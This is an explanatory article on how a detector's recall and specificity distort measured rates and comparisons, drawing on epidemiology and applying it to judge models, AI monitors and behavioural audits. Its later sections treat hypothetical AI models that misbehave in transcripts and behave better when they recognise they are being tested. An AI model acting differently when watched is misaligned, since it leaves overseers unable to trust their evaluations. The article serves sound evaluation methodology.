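# How imperfect detection rates distort measured differences between groups or models

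## How a detector turns a true rate into a measured rate

A detector is any instrument that sorts cases into categories, such as a blood test, a radiologist reading X-ray films, a human reviewer, or a language model that grades another model's output. Putting a case in the wrong category is called misclassification. The true rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that really have the property in question, and the measured rate is the share that the detector labels positive. The two rates differ unless the detector's false positives and false negatives happen to cancel. Errors in both measured rates carry over into any comparison between two groups of patients or two AI models. Epidemiologists worked out most of the theory from the 1940s onwards, and people who evaluate AI systems now face the same problem.

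Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts of an AI model at work contain misbehaviour. A detector flags 30 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 clean transcripts. That makes 75 flags, so the measured rate is 7.5%, against a true rate of 10%. The detector missed 70 of the 100 true cases, and most of its flags were false alarms, but someone who saw only the two percentages might think it fairly good.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
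|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour present | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

### Recall, specificity, precision and J

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the detector labels positive, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the detector labels negative, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%. Calculating any of the three requires knowing the true status of each case.

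Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 30 out of 75, or 40%. In medicine, it is called positive predictive value.

A detector can raise its recall by flagging more transcripts, but this lowers its specificity, so neither number alone is enough to rate it. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, argued that medicine needed an objective index for tests that succeed only in part. His index, now called Youden's J, is recall plus specificity minus one, or recall minus the false-positive rate. It runs from −1 to 1 (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). A perfect test has a J of 1, and a test that is equally likely to flag a true case and a clean one has a J of 0. The detector in the table has a J of 0.25, so it is 25 percentage points more likely to flag a transcript with misbehaviour than a clean one.

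Accuracy, the share of transcripts labeled correctly, is a poor substitute for these measures. The detector in the table labels 885 of the 1,000 transcripts correctly, or 88.5%, while a detector that never flagged anything would get 90%.

A detector's recall is different from the recall in "recall bias", which is epidemiologists' term for errors in what people remember about their own past. For instance, a study of statins and dementia may have recall bias if patients with dementia remember their past doses less well than other people do. Recall bias can cause misclassification, but a detector can have low recall without involving anyone's memory.

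### The measurement equation

A transcript can end up among the flagged ones in two ways. Either it contains misbehaviour and the detector catches it, or it is clean and the detector flags it by mistake. The first group makes up recall × true rate of all transcripts. The second makes up the false-positive rate times the share of clean transcripts. Adding the two gives

measured rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

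For the 1,000 transcripts, the measured rate is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.03 + 0.045 = 0.075. The equation is an instance of the law of total probability. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it that way in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, then solve it for the true rate.

Multiplying out the second term and collecting everything that contains the true rate turns the equation into a straight line:

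measured rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate.

The intercept is the false-positive rate, because a detector still raises false alarms when there is nothing to find. The slope is J, which is 0.25 for the detector above, so each additional percentage point of true misbehaviour adds only a quarter of a point to the measured rate. Apart from chance variation, that detector's measured rate always lies between 5%, when no transcript contains misbehaviour, and 30%, when all of them do.

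When J is 0, the line is flat, and the measured rate carries no information about the true one. When J is negative, the line slopes downwards, so more misbehaviour produces fewer flags. According to Edwards and colleagues, Rogan and Gladen argued in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that a process must detect disease better than chance to count as a test, which means that J must be positive.

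The measured rate is too low when misses outnumber false alarms, and too high when the reverse is true. In the table there are 70 misses and 45 false alarms, so the detector flags 25 fewer transcripts than actually contain misbehaviour, and the measured rate is 2.5 points too low. If only 20 of the 1,000 transcripts contained misbehaviour, the same detector would miss 14 of them and flag 49 clean ones, and the measured rate would be 5.5% against a true rate of 2%. The error changes direction because there are fewer true cases to miss and more clean transcripts to flag by mistake.

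Somewhere between these two situations the errors cancel. Setting the measured rate equal to the true rate and solving gives the crossing point:

true rate at which errors cancel = (1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − recall − specificity).

For this detector it is 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. Below that the measured rate is too high, and above it too low.

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) give the same formula in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, with a different example. Their imperfect test has a recall of 70% and a specificity of 90%, so it turns a true rate of 10% into a measured 16%. Its errors cancel at a true rate of 25%. They point out that the average is then right even though many individual diagnoses are wrong. By Youden's index, the medical test is a much better detector than the one in the other example, with a J of 0.6 against 0.25. Yet at a true rate of 10%, its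 measured rate is off by 6 points, while the weaker detector's is off by 2.5. A measured rate close to the true one is therefore no evidence that a detector works well, because the true rate may just be near the rate at which its errors cancel.

Collecting more data does not correct the error. With 1,000 transcripts, the usual 95% confidence interval around a measured 7.5% runs from about 5.9% to 9.1%, which excludes the true 10%. With 100,000 transcripts, it would run from about 7.3% to 7.7%. The interval describes random variation in the detector's output, so a larger sample only estimates the wrong number more precisely. Recovering the true rate requires inverting the equation, and that takes some knowledge of recall and specificity.

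### Why precision moves when the detector does not

Recall and specificity are each calculated within one row of the table, so changing the number of true cases need not affect them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, so it depends on both rows and changes whenever the balance between true cases and non-cases changes. The same detector, with 30% recall and 95% specificity, gives the following results at different true rates.

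| True rate | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| 6.7% | 6.7% | 30% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 40% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 86% |

If this detector were tested on a set made up half of misbehaviour and half of clean transcripts, six in seven of its flags would be correct. That share would fall to about one in eighteen on ordinary traffic with a true rate of 1%.

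Correct flags, as a share of all cases, equal the measured rate times precision, and also the true rate times recall. The measured rate divided by the true rate therefore equals recall divided by precision. The measured rate is too high when precision is below recall and too low when precision is above it. In the third line of the table, precision and recall are both 30%, so the measured rate is correct.

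False positives distort a measured rate most when the event is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a language model to label content and estimate the share of user views that go to content that breaks its policies. The paper works through a true rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all positive labels wrong, and with 90% recall the measured rate is about 90% above the true one. Low recall can at most reduce the measured rate to zero, while false positives can multiply a small rate many times over. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling instructions to keep false positives down while holding recall above a minimum, and treats sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect until someone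 has checked them.

Recall still matters for rare events. If specificity is almost perfect, the intercept is close to zero and the measured rate is roughly recall times the true rate, so a detector with 30% recall measures about 30% of the true rate. Diagnostic codes in medical records tend towards this pattern. According to Goldstein and colleagues, a code usually indicates that the patient has the disease, but the absence of a code is much weaker evidence that the patient does not.

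### From chest X-rays to judge models

The terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" come from mass screening for tuberculosis. In *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, Yerushalmy (1947) used "sensitivity" for the probability of a correct diagnosis in positive cases and "specificity" for that probability in negative cases. He compared four kinds of chest film taken from some 1,200 people in a Veterans' Administration institution, with five specialists reading each set independently. On the standard films, one specialist called 100 people positive and another called only about half as many positive. Yerushalmy also distinguished surveys that need a total from screening programmes that need to find the individuals. He observed that false positives make up for false negatives to some extent in a total. This is the cancellation described above, and it doesn't help patients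 whose disease was missed.

In a companion paper, *Outline of Statistical Treatment of the Problem of Diagnosis* (1947), the statistician Jerzy Neyman divided the sick into severe cases, which he assumed every reader would spot, and moderate cases, which he estimated had about a 54% chance of detection. He estimated that moderate cases made up 5.3% of the population and severe ones 2.1%, which implies an average recall of about 67%. In a population with only moderate cases, recall would drop to 54% with the same readers and the same films. The single recall figure in the simple equation is therefore an average over easy and hard cases, and it can be treated as constant while the true rate changes only if the mix of cases stays similar.

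In 1954 Bross examined how misclassification affects statistical inference. Standard significance tests on two-by-two tables assume that every case is in the right cell. He noted that this is reasonable for "lived" and "died", but much less so for a complex diagnosis or a mental-health survey that classifies people by their answers to a questionnaire. In 1968 *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, by Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, cited an already established formula for the difference between two misclassified rates. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen returned to the single rate. They showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of prevalence and gave the adjustment now named after them.

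In AI evaluation, the equation most often concerns judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call it "the classical misclassification relationship". "Positive" usually means a correct answer here, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the equation with a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its errors cancel when a model's true accuracy is 75%, so the measured accuracy is also 75%. A model that is right half the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The same structure applies when the judge picks the better of two answers. *Bias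 and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a raw win rate then estimates how often the judge prefers a model, which may differ from how often people do.

The equation also applies to monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and to behavioural audits, which test whether a model misbehaves in staged situations. Both label cases positive or negative, and both have a recall and a false-positive rate, even if nobody has measured them.

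Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, tried to measure recall for one judge, a model built into an agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. Across 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a smaller batch, the system caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that reviewers found. These are small numbers from one company's product (the 95% interval for 2 out of 9 runs from 6% to 55%). The gate reported no failures because it responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. The judge often did flag problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations.

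Applying the equation requires choosing which output counts as the detector, because the judge's notes and the gate's verdicts have very different recall even though they come from the same system. Recall must also be measured in the same units as the failure rate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall mainly over recurring patterns of failure, whereas a failure rate is the share of conversations or single turns that fail. They acknowledge that using their recall figure in an equation for failure rates gives no more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

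## Equal error rates: which comparisons shrink and which survive

Suppose AI model A misbehaves in 20% of its runs and model B in 10%, so the true gap is 10 percentage points and the true ratio is 2. The same monitor scans both models' transcripts, with equal recall and specificity on each. Epidemiologists call errors of this kind nondifferential misclassification. Sharing a monitor does not guarantee equal error rates, because one model's misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the other's. But equal error rates are the simplest case, and researchers often assume them when they judge how far a detector has distorted a comparison.

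### The gap shrinks by a factor of J

Each model has its own version of the measurement equation:

measured rate of A = false-positive rate + J × true rate of A

measured rate of B = false-positive rate + J × true rate of B.

The false-positive rate and J are the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other leaves

measured gap = J × true gap.

If the monitor has 30% recall and never flags a clean run, J is 0.3. It flags 6% of A's runs and 3% of B's, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If its specificity is 95% instead, J is 0.25, and it flags 10% of A's runs and 7.5% of B's, a gap of 2.5 points. False alarms add 4 points to A's measured rate and 4.5 to B's, because B has more clean runs to flag by mistake, and this narrows the gap by another half point.

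| | Truth | Recall 30%, specificity 100% | Recall 30%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for A | 20% | 6% | 10% |
| Rate for B | 10% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Gap, in points | 10 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ratio of misbehaviour rates, A to B | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Ratio of clean rates, A to B | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 2.06 | 1.37 |

The shrinkage factor, J, does not depend on the true rates, so a gap between two low rates shrinks by the same proportion as a gap between two high ones. Losing a point of recall shrinks the measured gap exactly as much as losing a point of specificity. In Lee and colleagues' example, the judge has a J of 0.6, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24, with measured scores of 84% and 60%.

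Some comparisons remain valid even when J is unknown. As long as J is positive, the models keep the same ranking, apart from chance variation. The ratio between two gaps also stays the same. If a third model, C, misbehaves in 40% of runs, its true gap to A is twice A's gap to B. The monitor with 95% specificity flags 15% of C's runs, so the measured gaps are 5 points and 2.5 points, which is the same ratio.

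### Missed cases leave one ratio alone

With perfect specificity, each measured rate is recall times the true rate. Dividing A's measured rate by B's cancels the recall, so the measured rates of 6% and 3% have the same ratio as the true rates of 20% and 10%. The ratio would still be 2 if the monitor caught only one case in twenty, although the estimate would be much noisier.

Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014), in *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, derived this result for studies that find deaths or cancers by matching people's names against a registry, so that a missed match is a missed case. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, showed it for clinical trials that use a questionnaire score to decide whether a patient has responded to treatment. In their hypothetical trial, 80%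 of treated patients and 40% of the control group truly respond. As recall falls from 100% to 50% with perfect specificity, the ratio of the measured response rates stays at 2, while the difference between them falls linearly from 40 percentage points to 20.

Low recall shrinks the odds ratio. Odds are the share of runs with misbehaviour divided by the share without it, so the odds ratio equals the ratio of misbehaviour rates divided by the ratio of clean rates. For the two models, that is 2 ÷ (80/90), or 2.25. Low recall doesn't change the ratio of misbehaviour rates, but it counts missed cases as clean in both models, which brings their clean rates closer together. The ratio of clean rates rises from 80/90 to 94/97, and the odds ratio falls to 2.06.

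This matters little for rare events, because both clean rates are then close to 100%, but the distortion can be large for common events. In Cappelleri and Chambers's hypothetical trial, the true odds ratio is 6, and a recall of 50% would reduce it to 2.67. Many statistical packages report odds ratios by default for logistic regression, so an analyst who relies on ratios to cancel out low recall may be reading the wrong kind of ratio.

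The effect of detection errors also depends on which outcome a report counts. With low recall and perfect specificity, "A misbehaves twice as often as B" remains correct. "A has 11% fewer clean runs than B" describes the same two models, but the measured difference would be only 3%. If the detector instead catches every case but raises some false alarms, the measured clean rate is specificity times the true clean rate, so the ratio of clean rates is preserved and the ratio of misbehaviour rates shrinks.

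### A few false alarms compress the ratio

False alarms put a floor under both measured rates. If the floor is high compared with the true cases that the detector catches, the ratio mostly compares one model's false alarms with the other's, and those are nearly equal. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula that depends on the detector only through its likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate:

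measured ratio = true ratio − (true ratio − 1) ÷ [1 + true rate of B × (likelihood ratio − 1)].

The monitor with 30% recall and 95% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 6. When B's true rate is 10%, the bracket is 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, so the measured ratio is 2 − 1/1.5, or 1.33. A smaller true rate for B brings both the bracket and the measured ratio closer to 1. The next table shows the measured ratio when recall is 30% and the true ratio is 2.

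| True rates of A and B | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 1.97 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| 2% and 1% | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.23 | 1.03 | 1.005 |

At the rates in the bottom row, a specificity of 99% hides almost all of a twofold difference. Better recall helps only in part. Moore and colleagues calculated that even with 99% recall and 99.9% specificity, a true ratio of 2 shrinks to 1.83 when the event rates are 1% and 0.5%. In simulations from *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, the median estimated odds ratio was only 1 to 3% above the true one when recall was equal but imperfect and specificity was perfect. At 99% specificity, there was always a noticeable bias towards no effect.

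Cappelleri and Chambers also reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) that used a questionnaire with 97% recall and 88% specificity to identify men with normal erectile function after 12 weeks. It put 48% of the treated men and 14% of the placebo group in that category, a ratio of 3.5. Correcting for the questionnaire's errors raised the ratio to nearly 19, but widened the gap only from 34 points to 41. Most of the 16 positive results in the placebo group were probably false alarms. The corrected ratio is very sensitive to small changes, because it rests on an estimated 2.6 true responders among 115 men. One more positive result in that group would have lowered it to about 13. Although the questionnaire was good by most standards, its errors made the ratio far less trustworthy than the gap.

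Moore and colleagues concluded that specificity matters more than recall for linkage studies, especially when events are rare. They recommended that these studies routinely repeat their analysis using only exact matches, which would probably give close to 100% specificity but miss many cases. This is good advice for estimating a ratio, but it doesn't help with estimating the gap in percentage points, because a stricter detector with a lower J shrinks that gap further.

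### The cost in runs

A smaller measured gap is harder to distinguish from chance. A common planning target is 80% power at the 5% significance level, meaning that the test finds a real difference of the expected size in 80% of repeated experiments, and wrongly finds one between equal models in 5%. With the usual normal approximation, the number of runs needed is

runs per model = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (a − b)²,

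where a and b are the measured rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

| Detector | Measured rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% and 10% | about 196 |
| Recall 30%, specificity 100% | 6% and 3% | about 745 |
| Recall 30%, specificity 95% | 10% and 7.5% | about 2,000 |

When the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3, the required sample size rises less than fourfold. The smaller gap alone would raise it about elevenfold, because the formula divides by the square of the gap, but rates of 6% and 3% also vary less from sample to sample than rates of 20% and 10%. False alarms cancel much of the benefit of that lower variation, because they add random variation to both rates without adding information about which model is worse.

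J alone is therefore a poor guide to the number of runs needed. A detector with 60% recall and 90% specificity has a J of 0.5 and preserves 5 points of the gap, compared with 3 for the detector with 30% recall and perfect specificity. But its false alarms add so much variation that it needs about 900 runs per model, compared with 745 for the other detector.

Extra runs improve only precision. One of the five myths about measurement error that van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020) discuss in *Reflection on modern methods* is that a large sample makes up for it. They note that when measurements are very unreliable, restoring the lost power can take 50 times as many observations or more. Even then, the gap measured by the monitor with 95% specificity would converge to 2.5 points instead of 10.

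### What "no significant difference" is worth

If A and B misbehaved equally often, their measured rates would also be equal, apart from chance, whatever the recall and specificity, because the same equation converts both true rates into measured ones. An ordinary significance test on the flags therefore keeps its false-alarm rate of about 5%, even with a very poor detector. Wang and Gustafson (2014) explain in *On the Impact of Misclassification in an Ordinal Exposure Variable* that equal errors typically leave the test of "no association" valid but bias the estimated size of the association. The test does lose power, as Bross showed in 1954 for tables with two groups and two outcomes.

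An experimenter who assumed a perfect detector would run each model about 196 times to get 80% power. If the detector has 30% recall and perfect specificity, the power is only about 30%. If recall is 30% and specificity is 95%, it is about 14%. Most such experiments would find no significant difference between the two models, even though one misbehaves twice as often as the other.

A non-significant result is weaker evidence that two models are equal when the detector is imperfect. With a perfect detector, such a result occurs 95% of the time if the models are equal and 20% of the time if their true rates differ by 10 points, so it favours equality by nearly five to one. With 30% recall, the figures are 95% and 70%, or about 1.4 to one. With 95% specificity as well, they are 95% and 86%, which hardly favours either possibility.

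A confidence interval shows how little a measured gap of zero can limit the true gap. Suppose a monitor with 30% recall and perfect specificity flags 9 of 200 runs for each of two models. The measured gap is zero, with a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either way. At this recall, each measured point corresponds to about 3.3 true points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of more than 13 points in either direction.

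If J is known, correcting the gap means dividing it by J, which enlarges the estimate and its standard error by the same factor. The corrected gap is larger, but the evidence that it differs from zero is no stronger. It is therefore a mistake to argue, as people sometimes do, that a significant difference is especially secure because it showed up despite a noisy detector. Greenland and Gustafson (2006), in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty*, reached the corresponding conclusion about the direction of an association.

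### The "towards zero" rule and its conditions

Epidemiologists often summarize this as a rule that nondifferential misclassification biases results "towards the null", which means towards a gap of 0 or a ratio of 1. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* repeats the rule "with some exceptions". The exceptions are easy to overlook because the rule conveniently lets researchers admit that their measurements are poor while claiming that the real effect must be larger.

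For two groups and a yes-or-no property, the derivation above requires J to be positive and the error rates to be exactly equal. Errors in the detector's labels must also be unrelated to errors in any other variable in the comparison, including the one that defines the groups. *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* (Jurek, Greenland and colleagues, 2005) adds that the errors must not interact with other sources of bias, such as the selection of cases. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples showing that nearly equal error rates are not enough. Much of this literature concerns errors in sorting people into exposed and unexposed groups. The formulas for those errors differ from the ones for a detector that labels outcomes, but the same kinds of exception arise.

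A negative J reverses the measured gap. If careful runs discuss rules more than misbehaving ones do, a monitor that reacts to any mention of rules or permissions might flag 30% of runs with misbehaviour and 40% of clean ones. J is then −0.1, and the monitor flags 38% of A's runs and 39% of B's. The measured gap is still J times the true gap, so it is small and makes B look worse than A, even though A misbehaves more often.

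Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, simulated 500 datasets of 5,000 people for each of 25 combinations of recall and specificity. The true risk ratio was 2, and the errors were in who was classified as exposed. When recall and specificity added up to 100%, so that J was 0, the average measured ratio was 1.00. When both were 40%, it was 0.93. That is below the null value of 1, so a harmful exposure looks slightly protective, although Whitcomb and Naimi describe the bias as towards the null in every scenario with misclassification.

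The rule can also fail when there are more than two categories. Suppose a judge grades each run as clean, minor misbehaviour or serious misbehaviour. Its only mistake is to grade 70% of serious cases as minor, and it does this at the same rate for both models.

| | True rate, A | True rate, B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 15% | 2% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Minor | 5% | 8% | 15.5% | 9.4% |
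| Clean | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

B's true rate of minor misbehaviour is 3 points higher than A's, but in the judge's output A's rate is about 6 points higher. This happens because A has many serious cases, and the judge labels some of them as minor. When the three categories are reduced to "minor or not", the false-positive rate is 11% for A and 1.5% for B, even though the judge's error rates across the three categories are the same for both.

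Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed similar examples with several levels of exposure. Odds ratios for the middle levels could move away from 1 or change direction, and in two examples the whole dose-response trend reversed. Misclassification can also make a hazard that exists only above a threshold appear to grow steadily with the dose. *Non-differential underestimation may cause a threshold effect of exposure to appear* describes how this happens when people in the top category understate their exposure and are counted in the middle ones, which raises the measured risk there.

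Wang and Gustafson proved that equal errors in a grouping with any number of categories cannot increase the power of a general test for differences between the groups, provided the outcome varies equally within each group. For a test of linear trend across ordered groups, however, they found artificial cases in which equal errors raised the power, in one case from 80% to about 93%. They could not say in general when this happens, and they warned against adding errors on purpose.

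Errors that depend on one another can create a measured gap where no real one exists. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 transcripts for two properties, misbehaviour and whether the model recognised that it was in a test. Recognition is actually present in 400 transcripts and misbehaviour in 200, and the two are unrelated, so the misbehaviour rate is 20% with or without recognition. A software fault cuts off half the transcripts at random, and the judge finds neither property in those. It labels the other half perfectly.

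The error rates are equal for each property taken alone. Recall for misbehaviour is 50% whether or not the model recognised the test, and specificity is perfect. But the judge labels all 500 truncated transcripts as showing neither recognition nor misbehaviour. Among the 200 transcripts labelled as showing recognition, 40 (20%) are also labelled as showing misbehaviour, compared with 60 (7.5%) of the other 800. The measured gap is therefore 12.5 points, although the true gap is zero, and a significance test would nearly always give a false positive.

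Health researchers face this problem when one questionnaire supplies both variables. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of people who report both their body weight and whether they kept to an exercise programme, where those who misreport one may well misreport the other. Much the same problem arises when a judge model fills in several fields from one reading of a transcript, so a comparison between two of those fields needs more caution than a comparison between two models whose identity is certain.

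### Averages and single results

Even when every condition holds, the rule describes the average over many repetitions of a study. Chance can push a single result in either direction. Jurek and colleagues trace the confusion between the average and a single result back to at least 1958, when two researchers applied the rule to one hypothetical result on circumcision and cervical cancer.

To find out how often the inference fails, Jurek and colleagues simulated 144 combinations of risk, exposure and error rates, running 10,000 trials of 10,000 people for each. In one scenario, half the people were exposed, the risk without exposure was 1%, the true risk ratio was 1.5, and exposure was classified with 80% recall and 80% specificity. The measured ratio averaged 1.28, closer to the null value of 1, as expected. But it was above 1.5 in 19% of trials and below 1 in 9%. When they raised the risk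 without exposure to 10% and changed nothing else, the ratio fell between 1 and 1.5 in practically every trial. The rule was reliable for single results only where chance variation was small compared with the bias.

Two AI models show the same behaviour, but A shows it twice as often as B. With 196 runs each and the monitor that has 95% specificity, the expected measured ratio is about 1.33. The measured ratio would still exceed the true value of 2 in about one experiment in nine, and B would look at least as bad as A in about one in five. With perfect specificity, the ratio has almost no bias, so roughly half of all experiments would overestimate it.

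Chance also affects the errors themselves, so two groups with the same probability of detection can have different proportions detected in the one dataset researchers see. In an example by Whitcomb and Naimi, a classification has a 90% chance of recognising an exposed person, whether or not that person later falls ill. If it recognises exactly 90% of exposed people in both groups, a true risk ratio of 2 becomes 1.83. If it happens to recognise 92% of those who fall ill and 87% of the rest, the ratio becomes 2.04.

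Van Smeden and colleagues point out that selecting for significance makes overestimates more likely. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 10 points, and an evaluator runs each only 50 times, using a detector with 80% recall and perfect specificity. The detector shrinks the expected measured gap to 8 points, but with so few runs, a gap typically has to reach about 13 points to be significant. Most of the significant results would therefore exaggerate the true gap.

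This weakens a common argument. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children’s IQ*, for instance, replies to the objection that urine samples measure fluoride exposure badly. It argues that errors unrelated to the outcome typically pull an association towards zero, so the true association may be stronger than the significant one observed. "May be" is defensible, and the argument concerns a body of evidence, where averages matter more than in a single study. But the fact that an association was significant despite the errors is no further evidence that the true one is stronger, and it may even be evidence against that if significant studies are more likely to be published.

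According to van Smeden and colleagues, about half of the original research articles in leading epidemiology journals mention measurement error as a possible limitation, but few investigate it. Researchers rely instead on rules of thumb, including the belief that errors must be equal if whoever measured the exposure did not know the outcome. Van Smeden and colleagues reject that belief, along with the ideas that analysis cannot address errors already in the data and that some kinds of study are immune. Even randomised trials are not immune, because doctors and patients who know the treatment may judge its results differently in each arm. From the "towards zero" rule, Jurek and colleagues conclude only that a single result is more likely to be an underestimate than an overestimate, provided the net bias from all sources really is towards the null. A stronger conclusion requires a very narrow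 confidence interval.

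## When the detector sorts cases into the compared groups

In the comparisons so far, the evaluator knew which model had produced each run, and the detector only judged what happened in it. For some other questions, evaluators need a detector to sort the runs into groups. One such question is whether an AI model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Evaluators usually have a judge model read the written reasoning and flag runs that mention a possible test. They then compare how often the model misbehaves in flagged and unflagged runs.

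When the judge misses an aware run, the run goes into the unflagged group and makes that group look more like the flagged one.

### Each measured rate is a weighted average

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it is aware of the test and in 10% when it is not, a gap of 8 percentage points. The judge flags 20% of the runs in which the model is aware and none of the others, and the evaluator identifies misbehaviour without error. If the model is aware in half of 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are as follows.

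| | Aware | Unaware | Total | Runs with misbehaviour | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Unflagged | 400 | 500 | 900 | 58 | 6.4% |

The measured gap is only 4.4 points, because 400 of the 900 unflagged runs are aware ones that the judge missed.

Two shares determine how far the groups mix. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is 100% here, because every flag is correct. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that truly lack the property, here 500 out of 900, or 56%. The measured rates are then

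rate in flagged runs = PPV × aware rate + (1 − PPV) × unaware rate

rate in unflagged runs = (1 − NPV) × aware rate + NPV × unaware rate,

and subtracting one line from the other leaves

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap.

For the example, that is 0.556 × 8, or 4.4 points. *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* (Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen, 2021) derives the same weighted averages for studies that compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. The derivation assumes that, within each true group, the outcome is unrelated to the flag. In the example, aware runs must misbehave equally often whether or not the judge flags them, and the same must hold for unaware runs.

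Youden's J cannot take the place of the predictive values. The judge's J is 0.2, which would suggest a measured gap of 1.6 points. The correct factor also depends on the size of the groups:

PPV + NPV − 1 = J × p(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)],

where p is the share of runs that are aware and q the share that the judge flags. With p at 50% and q at 10%, this gives 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09, or 0.556 again. Mistakes here are easy to make. Baum and colleagues point out that an earlier published analysis of vaccine studies had left out the division by the size of each observed group.

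Perfect specificity protects the ratio when the detector labels outcomes, but not when it sorts cases into the compared groups. The unaware runs misbehave five times as often as the aware ones, but the unflagged runs misbehave only 3.2 times as often as the flagged ones.

### Low recall does most harm when the property is common

If only 5% of the 1,000 runs are aware, the same judge flags 10 of them and misses 40. Those 40 are among 990 unflagged runs, so they lower that group's misbehaviour rate only from 10% to 9.7%. The measured gap is 7.7 points, close to the true 8. If 95% of runs are aware, the unflagged group contains 760 missed runs and just 50 unaware ones, and the measured gap shrinks to 0.5 points.

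With perfect specificity, the shrinkage factor is (1 − p) ÷ (1 − recall × p). It falls toward 1 − p as recall approaches zero, but never below it. Even a judge that caught only one aware run in a thousand would preserve at least 95% of the expected gap if 5% of runs were aware, and at least half of it if 50% were.

Although the bias is small, low recall leaves few flagged runs to analyze. If the judge flags 10 runs out of 1,000, most likely none of the 10 will contain misbehaviour, since the expected number is 0.2. But ten runs with a 10% misbehaviour rate would also show none about a third of the time, so the evaluator learns little without many more runs.

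False positives have the opposite pattern and, as when measuring a single rate, distort the result most when the property is rare. The next table gives the measured gap when the judge has 20% recall and the true gap is 8 points.

| Share of runs that are aware | No false positives | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
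| 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Simulations by Whitcomb and Naimi, in which 10% of people were exposed, show the same asymmetry. Missing 60% of the exposed people, without wrongly counting anyone as exposed, lowered the average risk ratio only from 1.98 to 1.85. Identifying every exposed person but wrongly counting 5% of the unexposed as exposed lowered it from 2.00 to 1.69. When a property is rare, evaluators should therefore accept many misses to avoid false flags, provided the cases they catch resemble the ones they miss.

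### Vaccinations and prescriptions missing from records

Baum and colleagues applied their formulas to influenza vaccination among people aged 65 and over in Finland in the 2016/17 season. For people aged 70 to 79, vaccination coverage was 51% in the national register and 64% in a representative survey. They treated the survey as correct and assumed that the register contained no false vaccinations, so the register's recall was 51 ÷ 64, or 80%. In the whole study population, 47% were registered as vaccinated, which at that recall implies a true share of 59%.

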